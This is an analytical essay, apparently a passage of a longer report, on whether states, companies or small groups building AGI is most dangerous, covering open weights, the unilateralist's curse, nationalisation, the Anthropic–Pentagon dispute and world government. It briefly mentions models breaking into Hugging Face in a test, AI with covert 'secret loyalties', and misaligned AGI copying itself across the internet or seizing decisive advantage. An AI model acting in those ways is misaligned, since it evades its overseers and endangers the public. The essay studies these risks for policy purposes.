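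Ho thinks most of the improvement may come from better data. Good data is expensive when people have to make it, but a developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% of the compute. Small models can learn only so much this way. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on a difficult mathematics contest, while the smallest of the models trained on its answers scored 29%.

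A group can avoid most of the training cost by downloading an open-weight model. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Running one is cheap and getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculate in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release.

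AI that does research might do work that a small group cannot afford to hire people for. OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, and five people with enough agents might one day do the work of a laboratory. But agents need chips, so a large company can run far more agents, and its lead might grow. Its advantage may still grow more slowly than its number of agents. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and combining the results could limit what millions of automated researchers achieve.

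The leaders will keep advancing while costs fall. Epoch AI finds that the cost of leading training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year, so by the time today's billion-dollar model could be trained for $1 million, the leaders might be spending about $25 billion on a run. A small group could therefore fall further behind and still become more dangerous. A model that can take down a power grid can do so even if better models exist, unless someone has used them to protect the grid.

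### The unilateralist's curse

If many groups could build AGI, the least cautious of them would decide whether anyone did. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains this problem, the unilateralist's curse, with an example in which several people can each take an action that would affect everyone. All of them want only the common good, but each has to guess whether the action would help, and some will overestimate its value. If the action is harmful, one person who wrongly thinks it would help is enough to cause the harm.

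Their clearest example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have released wild rabbits there, but hardly anyone had. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose each of n actors decides independently and has a probability p of wrongly going ahead. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, this chance is about 10% with five actors and about 64% with fifty, even though each actor is no more reckless in the larger group.

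Real developers tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same papers, start from the same downloaded models and talk to each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole field wrongly believes a certain method is safe. If it does, each group has a 20% chance of going ahead, and otherwise none does. Each group's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of fifty goes ahead is now 10%, instead of the 64% it would be if they decided independently. However, the outcome would be worse if the field were wrong, because about ten groups would go ahead at once.

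The danger also rises once one group has released something, because the others may see little point in holding back. It rises further because the people able to build AGI tend to be more optimistic about it than others who have thought about it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that someone who thinks a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out.

They propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is for each person to decide as if they were the most optimistic in the group, since that is when their decision makes the difference. In one of their examples, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead on any estimate of the action's value above zero, but if four people could act, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation higher. People can also agree to defer to a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists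 stopped research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. Those scientists could identify and meet each other, which strangers who have downloaded a model cannot easily do.

Laws can bind people who would never restrain themselves voluntarily. But Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone follows national law, the same problem reappears among countries, because the country that most favours the project is the most likely to permit it. A small group could then move there.

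Deferring to the majority has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A good historical record would also be weak evidence about AGI, because it can only include mistakes that people survived.

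### The case for open development

Ben Goertzel, who founded the decentralised AI platform SingularityNET, wants independent developers to win the race to AGI. In the TechFirst podcast episode *AGI*, he names four contenders: China's government and companies working together, the American government, the big American technology companies, and an open, decentralised coalition, which he favours. If China won, it might build surveillance and central control into the technology. The American government might use AGI mainly for military and intelligence purposes, and a company might use it to concentrate its own power. An AGI that anyone could run would have no single owner who could do these things.

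A second argument for open models is that more people can look for faults in them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made this point in a July 2024 essay supporting open-source AI, though Meta later moved towards closed models. The argument is strong when companies control what outsiders see. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access to its systems, but Zhipu cannot stop American government testers from examining a model they have already downloaded. Open models also let universities study safety without a company's permission.

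Publishing a model's weights protects against tyranny less than it seems to, because it does not distribute the chips needed to run the model. If a government had a million chips and a citizens' group had a hundred, the government could run 10,000 times as many copies of the same AGI. Open weights would still help another large company or state that wanted to resist. But a developer that publishes its weights cannot keep armies from using its work, even if it has no military aims of its own.

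#### Misuse and recall

Goertzel's plan also gives the technology to people who want to do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that, in a test, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. The fixes had not yet reached users, so an attacker could have attacked first. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy compared a rogue group releasing an AGI to the WannaCry ransomware, which caused chaos around the world although its makers seemed poorly organised.

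Some evidence points the other way. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. But two polls three months apart could easily miss a rare, severe attack, and defence is harder in biology, because a software update can't protect people from a new virus.

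The greatest weakness of open release is that nobody can undo it. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can add safeguards, block a user or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot make them install a safer version or delete the old one. Even if the many people looking for faults found a serious one, every copy already in use would still have it. This is a nuisance with ordinary software, but the first serious fault in a misaligned AGI might do so much harm that nobody would have the chance to find another.

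Delaying the release of a model's weights is a reasonable compromise. A company could keep a new model closed while outsiders tested it and defenders fixed the flaws it revealed, then release the weights if the testers found nothing serious. This would preserve much of the benefit of scrutiny. The case for ever releasing the weights weakens as models approach AGI, because one careless user could do more harm while the benefits to research stay much the same.

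### How long the barrier might last

Today the main danger from small groups is that they will misuse or modify a model that a company trained. They are unlikely to build the first AGI, but if it cost $10 billion to train, Ho's central estimate implies that training one of the same ability would cost $1 million about three years and five months later. His range runs from about two years to over eight. An AGI that was good at AI research might shorten this further, and a company that released its AGI's weights would give small groups access to it immediately.

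Governments could monitor large purchases of chips, but each year a group would need fewer of them to build AGI. The first company or state to build it would probably have a few years before the number of actors in the unilateralist's formula rose from a handful to hundreds. That time would be useful for strengthening computer networks, preparing for engineered diseases and deciding who may run such a system, but only if the first AGI was under control.

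## Comparing the three, and whether governments should take over

Six features of a builder affect how dangerous its work on AGI would be. States, companies and independent researchers differ on all of them.

| | States | Companies | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Two with the means to lead | About five leading American ones and several Chinese ones | Almost none today, perhaps hundreds if costs keep falling |
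| Enmity | High, since the loser might fall under the winner's power | Usually lower, since the loser keeps its legal rights | Low |
| Secrecy | Can classify research and jail people who leak it | Keep trade secrets, but sell products and lose staff to rivals | Easy to overlook, though many publish their work |
| Resources for safety | The most money, but few AI experts | Most of the experts, but safety competes with sales | Very little of either |
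| Who could stop them | Nobody, if they have nuclear weapons | Their own government | Their own government, if it finds them |
| Worst use of success | Conquest abroad or dictatorship at home | Private power over governments | Mass murder, or a release that nobody can undo |

The most important difference between states, companies and independent researchers is who could stop them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face went to the police, and American legislators could have restricted such tests. If the models had belonged to the Chinese or American armed forces, no foreign court or regulator could have done anything. A dangerous state programme continues until its own leaders end it or a rival attacks it.

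Enmity matters almost as much, because a government that expects the winner to dominate the loser may accept far more risk than a company would.

The worst ways a winner could use AGI differ less among the three than the table suggests. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government, whether it belonged to a company, a country or a coalition. A company in that position would no longer have to obey the law. So the legal difference between companies and states helps only if a government acts before the winner's lead becomes decisive.

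A full race between states would probably be the most dangerous kind, followed by a race between companies, while a race between independent researchers would be much less dangerous. But a race between states may never happen, while companies are already competing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state race has a 20% chance of happening and would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe, and that if it doesn't happen, the companies' race will continue with a 15% risk. The state race then adds eight percentage points to the total risk and the companies' race adds 12. Someone could therefore consistently think that state races are more dangerous and that companies are the more urgent problem.

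### When the ranking changes

A legal power to stop companies is useful only if a government uses it. The White House's accord with six companies is voluntary, and no American law limits how fast they can develop AI. If that continues, companies will be nearly as free as states, and there are more of them. In the racing model with full information, two bitterly hostile states were less dangerous than ten mildly competitive companies but slightly more dangerous than five. Without regulation, then, whether companies or states are more dangerous depends on how many companies can afford to keep up.

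Independent researchers would rank higher if AGI were cheap to build. If anyone with $1 million could build it, the number of builders would matter more than their lack of hostility, and the police could not watch them all.

The ranking also depends on how hard it is to align AI with its developers' goals. If alignment is very hard, the developers' intentions hardly matter, because the AI will not carry them out. The number of projects and how much they hurry then matter more. If alignment is easy, the main danger is what the winner does with an obedient AI. A state is then more worrying, because it already has an army, a police force and prisons.

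### Records from other technologies

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project's scientists took the danger seriously and correctly calculated that an explosion would not start a fusion reaction in the air. But only people inside the secret project could check their work before the first test, and the fullest written version of the calculation dates from 1946, a year after the test.

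The American weapons programme later miscalculated the power of a hydrogen bomb. Castle Bravo, tested in 1954, exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected six because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The Soviet record on biological weapons is worse. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning such weapons but secretly kept making them.

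Civil aviation is the most encouraging example for companies. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Manufacturers and airlines compete fiercely, but regulators can ground aircraft, and investigators independent of the companies publish what they find. Weaker oversight brought back some of the danger. American regulators left much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, which was hurrying to match a new Airbus, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

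Among small groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closest to causing mass death with advanced weapons. It had a great deal of money and members who were trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. A capable AI could supply the skill that Aum lacked. The cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. The Japanese police had the legal powers they needed, yet they had not stopped the cult after it killed seven people with the same gas nine months earlier.

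These cases are poor evidence about AGI. States have the worst record partly because they did the most dangerous work, and nobody knows how private companies would have handled nuclear weapons. Aviation became safe by learning from thousands of crashes, which would not work for AGI if the first serious accident left no chance to recover. The cases do suggest that outside inspection matters a lot for safety, since aviation had it and the weapons programmes avoided it. A government that took over AI development and classified it would prevent such inspection.

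### How the races feed each other

The race between companies and the rivalry between states are hard to separate in practice. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American technology companies have used the threat from China to win government money and avoid regulation. Transformer's article on Silicon Valley and the AI race, which is based on the paper, gives several examples.

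In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

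OpenAI's proposals for the government's 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. They included looser copyright limits on training data. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the same copyright argument as an example of companies using the race to oppose a specific rule.

Governments have accepted much of this. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the contractors Palantir and Scale AI lobbied for more money to counter China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that describing AI as an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice domestic regulation.

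Companies have used the threat from China to justify opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Officials should therefore be wary of any proposal defended mainly on the grounds that rejecting it would help China.

Talk of a race also affects Chinese politics. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its plan, which opened with the statement that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If they lose that argument and China speeds up, American companies will have better evidence the next time they warn about China.

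*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a view that the only real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. If so, part of the danger of the corporate race is that it could start a race between states. That would weaken the main safeguard against reckless companies, because a government that needs them to beat China will be reluctant to stop them.

### The case for a government takeover

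A government could nationalise AI companies or merge their work into a single national project under its direction. Supporters of either plan think fewer developers and better security would be worth the loss of competition.

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik expected governments to take over AGI development eventually, because no powerful army would leave it in private hands for long. He allowed for exceptions if AI improved too suddenly for officials to react, or if developers hid their work or moved to a friendly country. He thought that a dozen private developers might find it impossible to coordinate. Twelve developers form 66 pairs of rivals, any of which could come into conflict, while two governments form only one. Governments that understood the danger could also halt private development.

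But governments don't need to own AI companies to negotiate about them. The United States, for example, signs treaties that restrict private chemical manufacturers and enforces them through ordinary law. Tomasik's argument therefore supports governments setting rules for the race more strongly than it supports a government takeover.

Merging projects also reduces the number of builders who could make a fatal mistake. Suppose five American companies and one Chinese project each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 26%. Merging the five American companies into one project, with the same 5% risk, would cut that chance to about 10%. The benefit would be smaller if the companies tended to make the same mistakes.

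Leopold Aschenbrenner's main argument in 2024 was that private companies could not protect their models from theft by Chinese spies without the government's help. A government can vet staff, isolate networks and threaten spies with long prison sentences. Theft would erase the lead that he wanted to use for safety work. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### The case against

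Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They find the overall effect very unclear, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Their first doubt is about China. Pooling American compute might speed up American research and widen the lead over China, giving the United States time to slow down near the end. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A large government project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. If its purpose was to beat China, pausing might be politically hard for its leaders even with a comfortable lead.

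China's reaction matters especially because its government does not yet seem to be running such a project. Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralise compute, which any serious state attempt to build AGI would need, and China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI. An American takeover intended to win a race with China could therefore start that race. In the example above, merging the American companies would no longer reduce the total risk if it made both remaining projects rush enough to raise each one's chance of catastrophe from 5% to 14%.

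The loss of outside scrutiny is easier to predict. Rival companies have the expertise to find faults in each other's systems and a commercial reason to publicise them. They also publish safety research to look responsible. If there were a single secret project, few people outside it would know enough to object. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve the public but covertly serve one person or group. Someone could probably install such loyalties more easily if no independent experts were checking.

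A single project would also have less reason to share its AI, because few customers could take their business elsewhere. Competing companies have to sell good products cheaply, which spreads the benefits and gives the rest of society tools it could use to resist an abuse of power. A law could require a national project to do the same, but the government could repeal that law.

Even the security argument for a single project is mixed. One project has fewer systems to defend than several do, and it would probably get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its extraordinary security. The government could instead give several companies the same protection, or require them to pay for it.

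Hadshar and Davidson say they would look more favorably on a national project if several companies could not be made secure, if China lacked the compute to respond, or if regulation failed to control the race between American companies. In 2024 they thought such regulation was quite feasible. The record since then is less encouraging, because the most prominent American measure is an accord that nobody can enforce. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% would worry less about dictatorship and more about the number of projects.

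### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) draws on a court's opinion to describe a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government over how its models could be used. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused.

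The government then went further than cancelling a contract. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* (2026).

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about parallel measures taken under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but barred it from telling military contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

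On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other measure, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. The dissenting judge argued that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

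On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

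Supporters of state control can reasonably ask why company executives like Amodei, whom voters cannot remove, should decide what an elected government's army may do. But the public learned about the disagreement, and judges examined it, because Anthropic was separate from the government. In a national project, the same objection would have come from employees, who might have been imprisoned for speaking publicly.

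The dispute also shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. The Pentagon quickly found another supplier, and it could threaten Anthropic's business without owning any of it. A government with that power already has much of the control that nationalisation would give it, though a company can still take it to court.

### Scenarios and simulation games

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) explore these choices through eight future scenarios, sorted by whether one actor or several develop AGI and by who gains from it. They drafted the scenarios after reviewing the literature, then revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers.

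| Outcome | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | A coalition of democracies leads | America dominates, as in the 1990s |
| Its adversaries gain | A second cold war | China dominates |
| Both lose power | Many states and private groups deploy AGI with little control | An "AGI coup" |
| Development halts | A treaty follows a serious accident | War |

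Concentrating development raises the stakes in these scenarios, because the result, good or bad, depends so much on who leads and whether they can control their AI. The two scenarios in which America gains make different assumptions about whether defence can keep pace with attack. In the coalition scenario it can, so AGI can spread among companies and allies without destabilising the world. In the scenario of American dominance, AI finds security flaws much more easily than it fixes them, and the government takes direct control to stop the AI from spreading. The case for a government takeover is therefore stronger if AI mainly helps attackers.

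The treaty scenario is not very reassuring. The United States and China both sign, but inspections are patchy and each secretly continues its work because it suspects the other of doing the same.

Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their potential impact rather than their likelihood, and arranged them to fill the table with two for each outcome. The number of scenarios therefore doesn't indicate which outcome is more probable. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, who may have paid too little attention to politics.

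In the simulation game Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and AI companies and have to make decisions under pressure as the technology advances each turn. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and their colleagues, describes 43 games they ran over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often made international agreements, but these proved fragile. Company and government players had trouble reconciling their interests, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal.

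These findings are the impressions of the people who ran the games, and nobody randomly assigned players to games with or without a national project. The designers' beliefs about AI also shaped the rules. The games are better at revealing problems planners have overlooked than at showing which policy is safest. RAND has since run its own "Day After AGI" exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that participants respond to an invented crisis at a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. These exercises test how prepared the American government is, but they start from one country's point of view.

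### Control without ownership

Some people support a national project because they think one is inevitable and it would be better to design it well now. Hadshar and Davidson don't think it is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of companies, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. Governments will certainly want to be involved, but they can work through contracts and partnerships, as they do with weapons manufacturers.

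A government could get many of the benefits of a takeover without taking over. It could require companies to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. It could make the leading company sell cheap access to its models, or share the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute of its best one, so that no company gained an overwhelming lead. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a national project that would do only the initial training and safety testing. Private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them.

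Approval before training looks like the best of these while several companies are close to the frontier. It would address the number of competitors and the pressure to hurry, while still allowing outsiders to object. It needs a regulator with enough experts to understand what they are approving, which the United States does not have yet. A full takeover would make more sense in an emergency, for example if there were clear evidence that companies were losing control of their models and would not stop. Even then, the government should aim to shut down the dangerous work rather than be the first to finish it.

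An American regulator could refuse to let OpenAI train a model, but it would have no such power over the Chinese government. If China did not accept similar limits, the United States would have to choose between enforcing its own and trying to stay ahead.

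## The argument for a world government

National law stops at the border. People who want a world government think AGI makes that gap too dangerous to leave open, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Unsafe AGI built anywhere endangers everyone.
2. Some state will build it unless something prevents it.
3. States cannot reliably bind one another not to build it.
4. Only an authority above all states could do that.
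5. Therefore, safety requires such an authority.

If the premises are true, they show that a world government is necessary for safety, but not that it would be enough, since it might build an unsafe AGI of its own.

### Where the reasoning comes from

The idea that promises need an enforcer goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that people with no common power over them live in a state of war, even if most are peaceable, because each has to arm against neighbours he cannot trust. Agreements do not help, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He proposed that everyone submit to one sovereign. Hobbes saw that kings are in the same condition towards each other, but he did not propose a sovereign over kings. He thought their rivalry was bearable because it left their subjects free to work.

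The atomic bomb made that rivalry look much less bearable. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was explaining the physics in *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) when he learned of the attack on Nagasaki, and he broke off to write that either war or civilisation must end. He wanted an international authority to control all the world's uranium, be the only maker of atomic bombs, and have enough soldiers to protect both. No state could then resist it. But he feared this was "Utopian", because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up the means of destroying the other.

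Russell liked his second plan less but thought it more realistic. The United States could use its temporary monopoly to disarm every country that would not join it in a close alliance, if necessary through one or two short wars. Over the next few years he argued for something close to this. His 1946 essay *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* rejected appeasement of the Soviet Union. According to BRACERS, a catalogue of his letters, five American periodicals turned it down before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* defends him against the charge that he wanted an immediate attack. He proposed to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control, hoping it would give way.

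Albert Einstein wanted the same kind of authority but hoped to get it by persuasion. In an open letter, *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947, reprinted in the Mahurangi Magazine), he wrote that no nation would give more than "lip service" to treaties while it saw atomic energy and armaments as vital to its security. If the Soviet Union refused to join a world government, he wanted the other countries to form a partial one, provided they included at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial areas. Membership would stay open, and Soviet observers could attend every meeting. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), he added that this partial government should keep no military secrets.

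Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a version of the argument that covers dangerous technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a technology can't be uninvented. The main example is a hypothetical world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. It was luck that real bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

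His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
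- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, the general remedy is much more effective policing within states and much stronger global governance. He does not say whether this remedy would be worth its dangers.

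Others have discussed world government more briefly. Brian Tomasik favoured it in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk but warned against relying on it alone. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the London *Times* in 2017 that controlling threats from new technology might require "some form of world government", and added that this could become a tyranny.

### Does unsafe AGI anywhere endanger everyone?

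A country that builds a faulty atomic bomb mostly endangers itself and its neighbours. Misaligned AGI could copy itself across the internet, and if it became a superintelligence with a decisive advantage, it would endanger every country, wherever it was built.

The danger is smaller if someone else already has a stronger AI that works as intended. A careful country might then use it to find and contain a careless country's system. So the premise is most convincing for the world's first AGI. It holds for later ones too if attack stays much easier than defence, as it may in biology.

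The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical of Bostrom's claim that technology is making the world more fragile, and warned against relying too much on governance. This is a fair objection to a claim about all future inventions, but the argument about AGI requires only that one invention, AGI, be this dangerous.

### Will some state build it?

A government that was sure AGI would kill everyone, including its own people, would have no reason to build it. The premise therefore depends on governments being unsure, or disagreeing, about how dangerous AGI is.

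Bostrom shows how a government that saw the danger might go ahead anyway. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to find out whether it would. Their leaders would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have decided that a test was worth the risk.

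It takes only one such government. If falling costs eventually let dozens of states afford AGI, the unilateralist's curse will apply to them too.

The premise could become false without coercion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that if a single state learned to align AI and shared the method, others would probably adopt it, since no government wants to lose control of its own system. This would work well if the method added little time to development, but if it added a year, a state that was already behind might skip it.

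### Can states bind one another?

The argument for a world government depends mostly on the claim that states cannot reliably hold each other to an agreement not to build unsafe AGI. If they could, a world government would be unnecessary, even if unsafe AGI were as dangerous as anyone fears and every government were tempted to build it.

History gives the claim considerable support. Tomasik quotes Ted Greenwood, who studied arms control and concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had stopped the United States from making a technological change that it wanted and was able to make while the agreement lasted. Bostrom points to the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and getting rid of most of their weapons could have lowered the risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

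Some international bans on weapons have succeeded without a world government. Tomasik lists those on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers. But none of these weapons was likely to make its owner supreme, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban anyway. A government that expected AGI to bring a decisive advantage would have far more to gain by cheating.

The strength of the premise also depends on whether the states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement needs an enforcer. In a trust dilemma, each would hold back if it believed the other would, so the states need good evidence about each other much more than they need a sovereign. The more both governments fear losing control of AGI, the closer their race is to a trust dilemma, and the weaker the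 case for a world government.

The argument therefore depends on what leaders believe. A treaty might be enough for a danger that everyone recognises, but if some leaders dismissed the danger, an enforcer would be needed. Those leaders would also be the least likely to accept one.

#### How reliable is reliable enough?

The argument can use "reliably" in a stricter sense for treaties than for a world government. If the word means that no state could ever cheat, the premise is certainly true, but a world government would fail the same test. Countries with full legal power over their territory do not catch every criminal, and the Japanese police did not stop Aum Shinrikyo in time. If "reliably" means well enough to make the risk acceptable, a world government might pass, but so might a strict treaty between a few states. The argument works only if a world government meets the same standard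 that every treaty fails to meet.

Suppose, for illustration, that under a treaty there is a 2% chance each year that some state builds unsafe AGI, and that a world government would cut this to 0.5%. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such project would be about 33% under the treaty and 10% under the world government. The risk would be much lower under a world government, but it would not be zero. Someone who thought the world government itself carried a 25% chance of disaster over the same period might prefer the treaty.

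Bostrom also doubts treaties because they take a long time. Governments have to be persuaded, negotiate the details and deal with holdouts, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The time between the danger becoming obvious and the deadline for acting on it could be much shorter than that, so he thinks it unwise to rely on states improvising an agreement at that point. But setting up a world government would take longer than signing a treaty, which makes this a better argument for starting early than for choosing one over the other.

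### Four kinds of world authority

Even if treaties fail, it does not follow that only a world government could succeed. *What Is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world government is one form of singleton. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and the argument shows only that this ability is needed.

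Four candidates matter most for AGI:

| Kind of authority | Who decides | How it stops a state | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal world state | Representatives of the world's people | Its own courts, police and army | States must first give up their armies |
| Body with authority over AI alone | Officials appointed by member states | Inspection backed by force | It must be able to coerce nuclear powers |
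| Dominant state | That state's government | Military superiority | It may have to win the race first |
| Ruling AI | The AI | Superior ability | Someone must first build it safely |

#### A federal world state

In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein proposed a world government in which member states would pool their armed forces and keep only local police. He suggested mixing the troops and stationing them away from home, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire did with its regiments, so that local loyalties would not divide them. He wanted the government's powers limited to security, though he was not sure this would be possible.

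Critics doubted from the start that states would join a world government. *Atomic Bomb*, a 1946 article, asks what member of Congress would vote to abandon the American army or navy, how Russia could join a world government that protected private property, and how the United States and Britain could join one that did not. Einstein's answer was to let members keep any economic system, as long as their people elected their representatives by secret ballot. China's government would probably refuse even that condition today.

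A deeper difficulty is that the argument assumes states cannot trust each other to keep a treaty about AI. If so, it is hard to see why they would trust each other enough to hand over their armies, since each would worry that others had kept some forces back. The more firmly someone holds this assumption, the less they should expect states to form a world government by agreement.

#### A body with authority over AI alone

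The argument concerns one technology, so it seems to support an authority over only that technology. Schools, taxes and criminal law could stay with national governments. Bostrom's reasoning similarly supports institutions that can settle disputes when failing to do so would devastate civilisation. They would not need the power to make states cooperate on anything else.

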